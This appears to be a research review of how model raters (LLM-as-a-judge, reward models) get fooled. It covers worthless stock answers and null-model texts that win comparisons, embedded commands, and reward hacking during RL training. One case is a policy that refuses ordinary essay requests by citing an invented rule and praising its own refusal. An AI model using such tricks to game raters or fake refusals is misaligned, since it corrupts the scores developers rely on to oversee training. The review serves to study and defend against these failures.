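Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave 12 raters ten worthless answers to about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks. Four answers were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were stock phrases, in four languages, that introduce a solution without giving one. The raters also had the correct answer to each question and only had to judge whether the worthless answer matched it. The prompt for general-purpose models included an instruction to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

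| Rater | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one answer on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports rates of 80 to 90% for commercial models as well, but only open models reached that range in the original results.

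The rates behind the averages also differ widely between benchmarks. Claude accepted 0.7% of the worthless answers on a set of general questions and 28.2% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. GPT-4o accepted 3.6% on AIME but 21.5% on primary-school mathematics problems. A low rate on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

A plausible explanation is that the rater solves the problem itself, finds that its solution matches the reference, and credits the answer for work it doesn't contain. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B's average rate on the primary-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking the majority of five runs raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate on the same problems from 12.8% to 87.6%. With these changes, the larger Qwen model improved on average but still accepted 50.9%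 of the answers.

Larger models were not necessarily safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest worthless answers, but its agreement with people was too low for it to be useful as a rater (kappa 0.10). The 7B and 14B models had fairly low false-positive rates and agreed well with people. The 32B and 72B models had higher false-positive rates.

### Constant answers that win comparisons

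In pairwise rating, a worthless answer has to beat a real one. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested this with "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the prompt. People would never prefer such a text to a real answer. With a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the rater, the best null model nevertheless scored higher than the leading verified systems of the time:

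| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified system |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length adjustment was meant to stop systems from winning with long answers. The null model's text was short, and the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Texts that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful text confused the rater about which parts of the prompt were the answers. An early version won 76.8% of comparisons (adjusted for length) with GPT-4, but only 2.9% with Llama 3 8B and 0.4% with Llama 3 70B. Versions tuned to each Llama model won about 95% with both. A rater that resists one misleading text may therefore still accept another tuned to that rater.

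These results describe raters from 2023 and 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest. But they show that a system can rank high on an automatic leaderboard without answering the questions. Reading a few dozen of the null model's answers would have exposed it.

### Embedded instructions

Simple commands to the rater have worked less well than their reputation suggests. A direct order to choose the null model's answer won less than 1% of comparisons with GPT-4. When Deng and colleagues replaced students' science answers with stock phrases, commands to give a good grade, and imitations of the grading format, Qwen2.5 72B rejected over 90% of these replacements.

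The same model accepted two thirds of the worthless answers in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The prompt from Deng and colleagues included a rubric and five possible labels, some meant for irrelevant or off-topic answers, while the prompt from Zhao and colleagues allowed only yes or no. The questions also differed, so the two studies can't show which difference mattered. In some of the remaining failures, the model used the reference to invent a justification for an empty answer, which fits the explanation above. In others, it mistook a claim about the answer's quality for the student's own comment and gave partial credit.

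Carefully tuned text is more dangerous. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 15 attack techniques in which the strongest could make raters label every harmful output safe.

### What newer and specialised raters accept

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested raters with 14 worthless patterns on 471 mathematics problems. Thirteen of the patterns came from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), where a policy had discovered two of them during training. The table shows the results for two patterns and, where the researchers measured it, balanced accuracy on ordinary answers.

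| Rater | Accepts a lone symbol | Accepts a stock opening | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 86% | 0.987 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier 1.5B | 63% | 61% | 0.979 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13% | 37% | 0.933 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 84.7% | 3.2% | |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0% | 1.5% | |
| xVerify 0.5B | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% | 0.985 |

A rater's accuracy on ordinary answers barely predicts whether it will reject worthless ones. Qwen2.5 7B and xVerify, a small model trained only to compare an answer with a reference, are about equally accurate. But Qwen accepts the stock opening on most problems, while xVerify accepts each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems.

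R1-Distill-Verifier is a version of the DeepSeek model trained further as a rater. It is more accurate than the original and much easier to fool. The training may be responsible, but Lyu and colleagues also gave it a different prompt, which included the question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

The two newest models, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, resist most of the patterns. Qwen3.6 accepted a fake system message on only 0.6% of problems, compared with 30% for the older Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B. But Qwen3.6 accepted another pattern, a lone symbol, on 84.7% of problems. Its average false-positive rate over all 14 patterns would be only about 6%, which would hide this failure. Neither this study nor the one by Zhao and colleagues tested the leading commercial models of 2026.

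A policy might not exploit a flaw with a high false-positive rate if the policy rarely produces the pattern that triggers it.

### Raters of harmful content

A rater can also fail when nobody is trying to mislead it. Safety researchers attack a chatbot with specially written requests, then have a model rater decide whether its replies are harmful. The attack targets the chatbot, but it also changes the kind of text the rater receives.

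*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four raters of harmful content with human labels. The raters judged replies from four chatbots, each tested with plain harmful requests and four other attack methods. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, the raters' average accuracy was between 53% and 57% (the paper gives both figures). Earlier validation of such raters had found high agreement with people.

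The researchers attribute the fall to a change in the data. A validation set may contain many plain refusals and openly harmful instructions, which are easy to tell apart. A chatbot under attack also produces garbled replies and replies that start to comply, then change the subject. Suppose a rater correctly clears 99% of plain refusals but only 50% of these half-compliant replies. If 90% of the harmless replies in the validation set are plain refusals, its specificity is:

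0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.94

If only 20% of the harmless replies under attack are plain refusals, it is:

0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60

The rater itself is the same in both cases.

However, the "coin flip" result comes from an unusually hard set of replies. People labelled only replies that another rater, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals. If 800 of 1,000 replies were refusals that every rater classified correctly, and a rater were right on 55% of the other 200, its accuracy over all 1,000 would be 91%. The attack also can't be the only cause of the errors, because accuracy was low even for plain requests without any attack text. For those requests, one rater was right on only 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B.

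The finding still matters for research on attacks, because flagged replies count as successes. The paper multiplies each reported success rate by the share of flagged replies that were harmful. If a rater reports success on 80% of requests but only 30% of its flagged replies are harmful, the corrected rate is 24%. The Best-of-N method can try up to 10,000 variations of each request, which gives the rater many chances to make a mistake. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

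To reduce the problem, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first. Researchers could also have people label some replies from the attack under study, including unflagged ones.

### Running a robustness audit

An audit for misleading inputs needs a few hundred prompts and a set of worthless answers:

1. Take prompts from the rater's real use, covering every type of question it will face.
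2. Prepare several kinds of worthless answers, such as blanks, stock phrases, unsupported claims of correctness and good answers to a different question. Include more than one version of each.
3. Rate them with exactly the prompt, settings and answer extraction used in practice.
4. Calculate the false-positive rate for each version separately, and report the highest as well as the average.
5. Rate some good answers too, because a rater that rejects everything would have a false-positive rate of zero.

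Step 2 calls for several versions because similar texts can have very different effects. Lyu and colleagues found that a single text's false-positive rate could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points.

Step 3 matters because the acceptance rate depends on the prompt as well as the rater. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B was not shown the question and accepted an average of 6.1% of the worthless answers to competition-style mathematics problems, with no single answer accepted more than 22.2% of the time. Lyu and colleagues also left out the question but worded the prompt differently, and the same model accepted a stock opening on 86% of their problems.

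If the rater accepts none of n worthless answers, its true false-positive rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no acceptances is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a rater accepts a misleading pattern on none of 100 prompts, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so it falls to 1% with 300 prompts and to 0.64% with the 471 problems used by Lyu and colleagues. If an audit finds no acceptances for any of 14 patterns and the team wants 95% confidence in all 14 bounds at once, the 3 becomes about 5.6, and the bound for 471 problems rises to 1.2%.

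A rate this low can still matter if someone can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.6% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 45%. The bound also covers only the tested patterns and similar prompts, not text that someone has tuned to the rater.

### Defences and their cost

The most direct defence is to separate the answer from the instructions. A developer can put the answer in its own field, remove any text that imitates the field's boundaries, and tell the rater to treat everything inside as material to be rated. This is sensible and easy to do, but none of these studies measures its effect separately. Labels around the answer are not enough, since the null models and stock answers succeeded against prompts that already had them. Separation also can't stop a lone punctuation mark from misleading the rater, because the mark contains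 no instruction.

Filters reject suspicious answers before the rater sees them. Zheng, Pang and colleagues tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. They used the strictest threshold that let through all of GPT-4's ordinary answers, but the filter also passed the null-model text that won 76.8% of comparisons. Keeping the rater's exact prompt secret didn't help much either. Text tuned on reworded versions of the prompt still won 92.1% of comparisons when Llama 3 8B was the rater and used the original prompt.

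Simple rules work better against known patterns. The detectors that Lyu and colleagues wrote for their 14 patterns recognised all 6,123 examples in a test collection and flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions. But new wording can avoid such rules. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted a phrase similar to one of their stock openings on 16.1% of primary-school problems.

A stricter rule could require a final answer in a fixed format, which would reject every empty answer but also some correct ones. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 responses by hand and found five that were correct but lacked the required box around the answer, equivalent to about 0.3% of responses when weighted by their normal frequencies. Replacing the model rater entirely with fixed rules would reduce accuracy far more. A rule-based checker reached 67% accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of answer checking, while most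 of the model raters scored above 90%.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a rater on failed cases, adding 20,000 worthless answers to 160,000 ordinary examples. Each worthless answer was only the first sentence of a model's solution and was labelled as wrong. A rater trained on the ordinary examples alone is a fair comparison because it also started from Qwen2.5 7B and used the same prompt.

| Measure | Ordinary examples only | With worthless answers added |
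|---|---|---|
| Average false-positive rate | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest false-positive rate | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| Kappa with people | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy, VerifyBench | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy, VerifyBench-Hard | 82.5% | 84.4% |

The extra training hardly reduced accuracy, and improved it on the harder test. Untrained Qwen2.5 7B accepted 12.6% of the worthless answers. Training on the ordinary examples alone produced most of the improvement over that figure, though the change of prompt may explain part of it. The ten test answers did not appear in the training data, so the rater had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. But the added examples were mostly openings without a solution, much like the stock answers in the test. Someone who tuned a text against the retrained rater might still find one that it accepts.

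## Reward hacking when a model is trained against the rater

Reinforcement learning automatically tunes a model's outputs to score highly with a rater, whether a high score reflects quality or a mistake by the rater. Suppose a rater gives full marks to a worthless kind of answer that makes up one in 1,000 of the model's outputs. A validation set of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no such answer, so the rater would probably pass the test. But if the model writes 1,000 answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 is a worthless answer with full marks.

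Researchers call this way of choosing an answer best-of-n sampling. It leaves the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and can turn a rare kind of answer into the usual one, as in the earlier example of self-praise.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people to label the comparisons for training proxy reward models. They then optimised against the proxies and used the gold model only to score the results. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell.

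A simple formula describes the gold curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives it for reinforcement learning as:

gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the model it started as. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward changes as follows:

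| d | KL divergence | Gold reward, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at d = 4.5 and is back to its starting value when d is 2.7 times as large. This ratio is the same for any α and β. A team that sees only the proxy reward can't tell when it has passed the peak.

Larger policies gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold rewards was about the same. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model raised the proxy reward at a given distance from that model, but didn't measurably improve the gold reward.

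Newer models behave similarly to those in these older experiments. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and explains 97 to 99% of the variation in the paper's results.

### Which flaw the policy exploits first

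These curves don't identify the flaw behind the fall in gold reward. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict it for raters of maths answers, using the 14 worthless patterns from their audit. A pattern can spread only if the policy produces it and the rater accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × false-positive rate

In this invented example, the policy writes 256 answers per step:

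| Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock opening | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| False claim of correctness | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |

The policy will probably exploit the stock opening first because it earns more reward at the start of training, even though an audit of the rater alone would rank the false claim as the more serious flaw.

The policy in the experiment, Qwen2.5 1.5B, produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so a pattern could be common in one version and rare in another while the rater's false-positive rate stayed the same. Before training against the rater, they measured how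 often each version produced each pattern and recorded the exposures.

They then carried out 36 main runs of 300 steps, with the rater's verdict as the only reward:

- 24 core runs combined four raters, hard and easy problems, and the three versions of the policy.
- Nine runs tested three other raters on hard problems.
- Three control runs used a policy without planted patterns.

A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong answers that contained it and passed the rater rose by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, none of which were control runs.

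| Score known before training | Runs where it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUROC, core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Rater's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. The 0.379 for accuracy means exploitation was more common with the raters that did better on ordinary answers. On hard problems, for instance, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate DeepSeek model it came from in only one.

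The comparison with accuracy overstates exposure's advantage, because the core runs included only four raters and accuracy gives all 14 patterns in a run the same score. The false-positive rate is a fairer comparison, and at 0.937 it already separates exploited from unexploited patterns well. Exposure is most useful for predicting which of several accepted patterns comes first.

Lyu and colleagues tested this more directly in six further runs. They planted only two patterns in each run, at 3 to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose them so that exposure pointed to a different pattern than the false-positive rate or frequency did. Exposure identified the right pattern in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone was wrong in four runs, and frequency alone was wrong in the other two.

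Exposure also roughly predicts when hacking will start. In the main runs, it began after about 280/exposure steps. By this estimate, the stock opening in the example would take over at around step 90, and the false claim on its own at about step 120. In the six later runs, hacking began sooner, at 62 to 73% of the predicted step.

Fixing one flaw didn't stop the hacking. In four repeated runs, a rule rejected one pattern. When the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, the policy still exploited a different pattern, the same one as before. When the rule instead blocked that exploited pattern, the policy exploited another, only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure had predicted the exploited pattern in three of the four runs.

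The prediction covers only the first pattern to spread, because exposure describes the policy before training. If the stock opening spreads to nearly every answer, the rater accepts about 60% of each group. An answer with the false claim has a 90% chance of acceptance, so it usually scores above the group average, and training makes the false claim more common. In six runs, a second pattern replaced the first in this way, and it always had a higher false-positive rate than the first. This can happen only if the policy still produces the second pattern, which had already disappeared in one run.

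The evidence comes from a single small policy trained on maths problems with whole-number answers. In the main runs, planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a policy's data would normally contain. The 12 hacked runs started from three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent results. A larger model could find a flaw outside the 14 patterns, and researchers can calculate exposure only for patterns they have thought of.

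For known patterns, the check takes only about 4,000 sampled answers, or 5% of what the policy generates in one of these runs. If a pattern appears in none of them, its exposure is at most 0.19, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited first in any of the runs.

### Why hard prompts matter

All the hacking in the main runs occurred on hard problems. Twelve pairs of core runs differed only in difficulty, and in seven of them the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not the easy ones.

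The GRPO advantage explains much of this. When the rater gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and accepts a share q of a group of eight, the advantage of an accepted answer is:

advantage = √(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

The 7 appears because the procedure uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers. An accepted answer's advantage is 2.5 if the rater accepts only that one out of eight, but 0.35 if it accepts seven. A worthless answer that the rater accepts therefore has a large effect on the policy when the problem is hard, because it may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. The effect is smaller on an easy problem, where several correct answers are also rewarded.

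In the first ten training steps, the easily fooled raters accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 65% of answers to easy ones. An accepted worthless answer therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

A rejected answer has a negative advantage, so the average effect of a pattern depends on how its false-positive rate compares with the rater's usual acceptance rate. Apart from a constant, this average is:

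average advantage = (false-positive rate − q) / √(q × (1 − q))

| Pattern | Hard problems, q = 20% | Easy problems, q = 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Stock opening, accepted 60% of the time | +1.00 | −0.10 |
| False claim, accepted 90% of the time | +1.75 | +0.52 |

On easy problems, training would make the stock opening rarer, because an ordinary answer is more likely to earn the reward. A score that multiplies a pattern's average advantage by its frequency reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the core runs, slightly above exposure. Using this score can also change the prediction. In the example, the stock opening scores higher than the false claim if the rater accepts less than 30% of ordinary answers, and lower if it accepts more.

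This suggests that a rater is most vulnerable to reward hacking on problems the policy usually fails, which are also the problems where developers have most to gain from training. The experiment doesn't fully isolate difficulty, because the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two sources.

### Weak and strong rubric raters

Outside mathematics, a worthless answer is harder to define, and an answer can get better in some ways while getting worse in others. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They used a weak rater (GPT-4o-mini), a strong rater (GPT-OSS-120B), and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the gold rater.

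Before training, the weak rater agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong rater agreed on 92% of both. To follow the rater's mistakes during training, Mahmoud and colleagues calculate an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training rater marks it as met now but didn't 25 steps earlier. If 100 equally weighted criteria are newly credited and all three panel members reject 40 of them, the rate is 40%.

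| Training rater | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

The levels are high partly because newly credited criteria include many borderline cases, on which any rater makes more mistakes. The rate can also rise without any new hacking if the policy stops improving, because the newly credited criteria then no longer include real gains, and random changes in the rater's judgments make up a larger share of them.

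HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, gives better evidence of harm. When the policy was trained against the weak rater, its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, whereas with the strong rater the score was still rising at the end of training.

GPT-5.4 sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the rater accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as naming one of two required symptoms. In 35%, it credited something the answer implied but didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak rater made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

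### Good scores on an incomplete rubric

The strong rater in this study applied the rubrics fairly well, but the trained policy still seems to have got worse in important ways. On the medical questions, the panel of three models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

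The panel also scored several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics help to explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% was on avoiding errors and unwanted content. During training, the share of things to include that the policy got right rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The approximate effect on the rubric score is:

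0.902 × 14.9 − 0.086 × 2.0 = +13.3 points

The small loss hardly affects the total, so adding more material reliably earns reward under such a rubric. The answers did become longer and contain more incorrect claims, but the link between the rubric and these changes is only a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

The 78.4% also calls for caution because the panel consists of models, and people checked its verdicts on single criteria, not its overall preferences. Asking the panel to score conciseness may have made it pay more attention to length than a patient would. Each setting had only one training run. Still, all three models preferred the original, and the result went in the same direction in all four main runs. Training with the strong rater did less damage, lowering the panel's overall score on medical questions by 0.95,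 compared with 2.26 with the weak rater.

### Detecting when hacking begins

The panel needs three model calls for each criterion, which is expensive to repeat throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, that uses only the policy:

1. Show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each prompt.
2. Calculate how probable the policy would find each word of those answers if it had not seen the rubric.
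3. Subtract the average log-probability with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.2. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak rater, the training reward ended the run at or near its highest value, so it didn't indicate when to stop training. The gap can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric it was given.

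Wang and colleagues tested detection in runs where they knew the bias in advance. They trained Qwen3 4B on instruction-following and health tasks, using an ordinary rater's score as the reward and adding 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The gap between the reward and the ordinary rater's score therefore showed the bias during training.

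They date the start of hacking to the step when the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature have both passed their thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and use the most common result.

| Task | Feature | Start of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
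| Instructions | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, shows whether the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contain it, the ratio is (0.20 / 0.80) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 2.25. Features with a low ratio took longer to spread, perhaps because training on real quality was making them less common. With six runs, this pattern is only suggestive.

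Two of the eight combinations of task and feature led to no hacking, probably because the policy rarely produced those features. This fits the idea of exposure, since a bonus can only reinforce features the policy produces.

Hacking reduced performance on the tasks themselves. The policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the original model and 47.4 for a policy trained without a bonus. But hacking did not always lower scores on Arena-Hard, where a model rater compares answers in pairs. Of the policies trained on instructions, the one with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the one without a bonus.

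Wang and colleagues then built an agent that uses ordinary training logs to find when hacking began. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the ordinary rater's separate score. It compares early answers with late ones to look for a feature that has become more common, then counts that feature with code and narrows down the step at which it began to spread.

The best version was off by 120 steps in total over the six runs, and 82 of those came from the fixed format, which spread slowly and had no clear starting point. Two simpler monitors that examined the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six cases. A single answer with a polite blessing looks harmless, so a monitor has to compare answers over time to detect the problem. Each run had a single planted bias, so a real rater with many overlapping biases would probably be harder to monitor.

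### Raters that reason before scoring

A rater that reasons before it gives a score might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold rater, which scored answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some with reasoning and some without. They then trained policies against these smaller raters.

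Every policy trained against a non-reasoning rater ended up hacking it. The policies' scores from the training rater rose almost to the maximum while their gold scores fell. Larger raters delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Gold scores kept rising with most of the reasoning raters.

| Rater used in training | Agreement with gold rater before training the policy (alpha) | Gold score of the policies |
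|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not shown the gold rater's reasoning | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold rater | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold rater | 0.893 | Kept rising |

Agreement on a fixed test set didn't predict these outcomes. Training against the rater with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while training against the one with the lowest agreement produced policies with high gold scores.

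Those high gold scores came from a trick rather than better answers. Liu and colleagues checked 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained against the 4B reasoning rater and found the same trick in all of them. For example, when asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, the policy refused and cited an invented platform rule against writing essays. It then added a marker to suggest that the answer had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and the text of the invented rule. GPT-OSS-120B gave such outputs high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn against this trick.

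The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a rater not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the small Llama model ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3. The policy did less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, scoring 39%. Another policy, trained against a rater that compared answers in pairs, scored 86% on those prompts. Its outputs included made-up requirements, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as the user's, so it marked down the other answer for not meeting them.

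The raters probably differed because the ones trained on the gold rater's reasoning also picked up its weaknesses. A policy that learned to exploit one of these raters could then exploit the gold rater too. The raters that were not trained on this reasoning had different weaknesses, so the gold rater could detect the bad outputs. If this is right, policies also hacked the reasoning raters, but the gold rater did not detect it.

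A rising gold score proves less when the gold rater is also a model, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues. A policy that misled both the training rater and the gold rater would produce a gold-score curve with no peak. Using gold raters from several developers, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. The refusal trick worked on two different models, both from OpenAI, with different prompts and rating methods, though reading 100 outputs was enough to expose it.

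### Whether benchmarks predict training outcomes

Training a policy against every candidate rater takes a lot of compute, so developers usually choose a rater by its benchmark score. Most of the evidence on whether this works concerns reward models.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 user votes on the results in Chatbot Arena. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original Llama, although the differences were within the margin of error. The best predictor of users' votes was how often a reward model agreed with people on single pairs of answers. The researchers report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and the outcome of training.

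How well a reward model ranked whole systems had almost no relation to the result of training. A rater that is good for comparing products can therefore be poor for training, which depends on its scores for individual answers. A reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the result better than its average performance, with a correlation of up to 0.80, possibly because the policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

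With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The training method was also a mild test because each reward model scored a fixed set of 16 answers per prompt only once, and the policy learned from pairs of these answers. The policy did not generate new answers in response to the scores, which is how the policies in the other experiments found their rater's flaws.

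An older benchmark, RewardBench, did worse in the same study. Among these nine models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with lower results from users. The researchers had picked models that already scored well on RewardBench, so the differences between their scores may have had little to do with quality.

Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), has a similar limitation. The paper compares benchmark scores with results from PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Six reward models closely matched to the policy scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Reward models built on a different base model, or trained on different kinds of prompts, could do well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but still give worse results in PPO.

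*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 and how much the policy improved. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted improvement much better. The study measured improvement with another reward model, so the problem with gold raters applies here too. However, the trends were similar when a GPT model compared the answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its results correlate more strongly with training results than those of other benchmarks do.

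Generative raters, which write out their reasoning like the model raters in the rest of this report, have the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative raters, Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three benchmarks. It used each to train a Qwen3 8B policy under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3 14B kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, coding and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

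## Designing raters that are harder to exploit

A rater's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it will work in training, so developers also try to make raters harder to exploit. They can change what the rater reads, how they write the rubric, how training uses the scores, how many raters vote, and what they monitor during training.

### Reference answers and guidelines

A rater makes fewer mistakes when it doesn't have to solve the task itself. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) give raters "privileged information" that the model being rated doesn't receive, such as a worked solution, guidelines for a particular prompt, earlier human ratings, or a detailed caption when the question is about a picture. In one example, a user asks for a wifi password, and the picture shows an integral whose value is the password. A rater with the solution only has to compare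 the model's number with the correct one.

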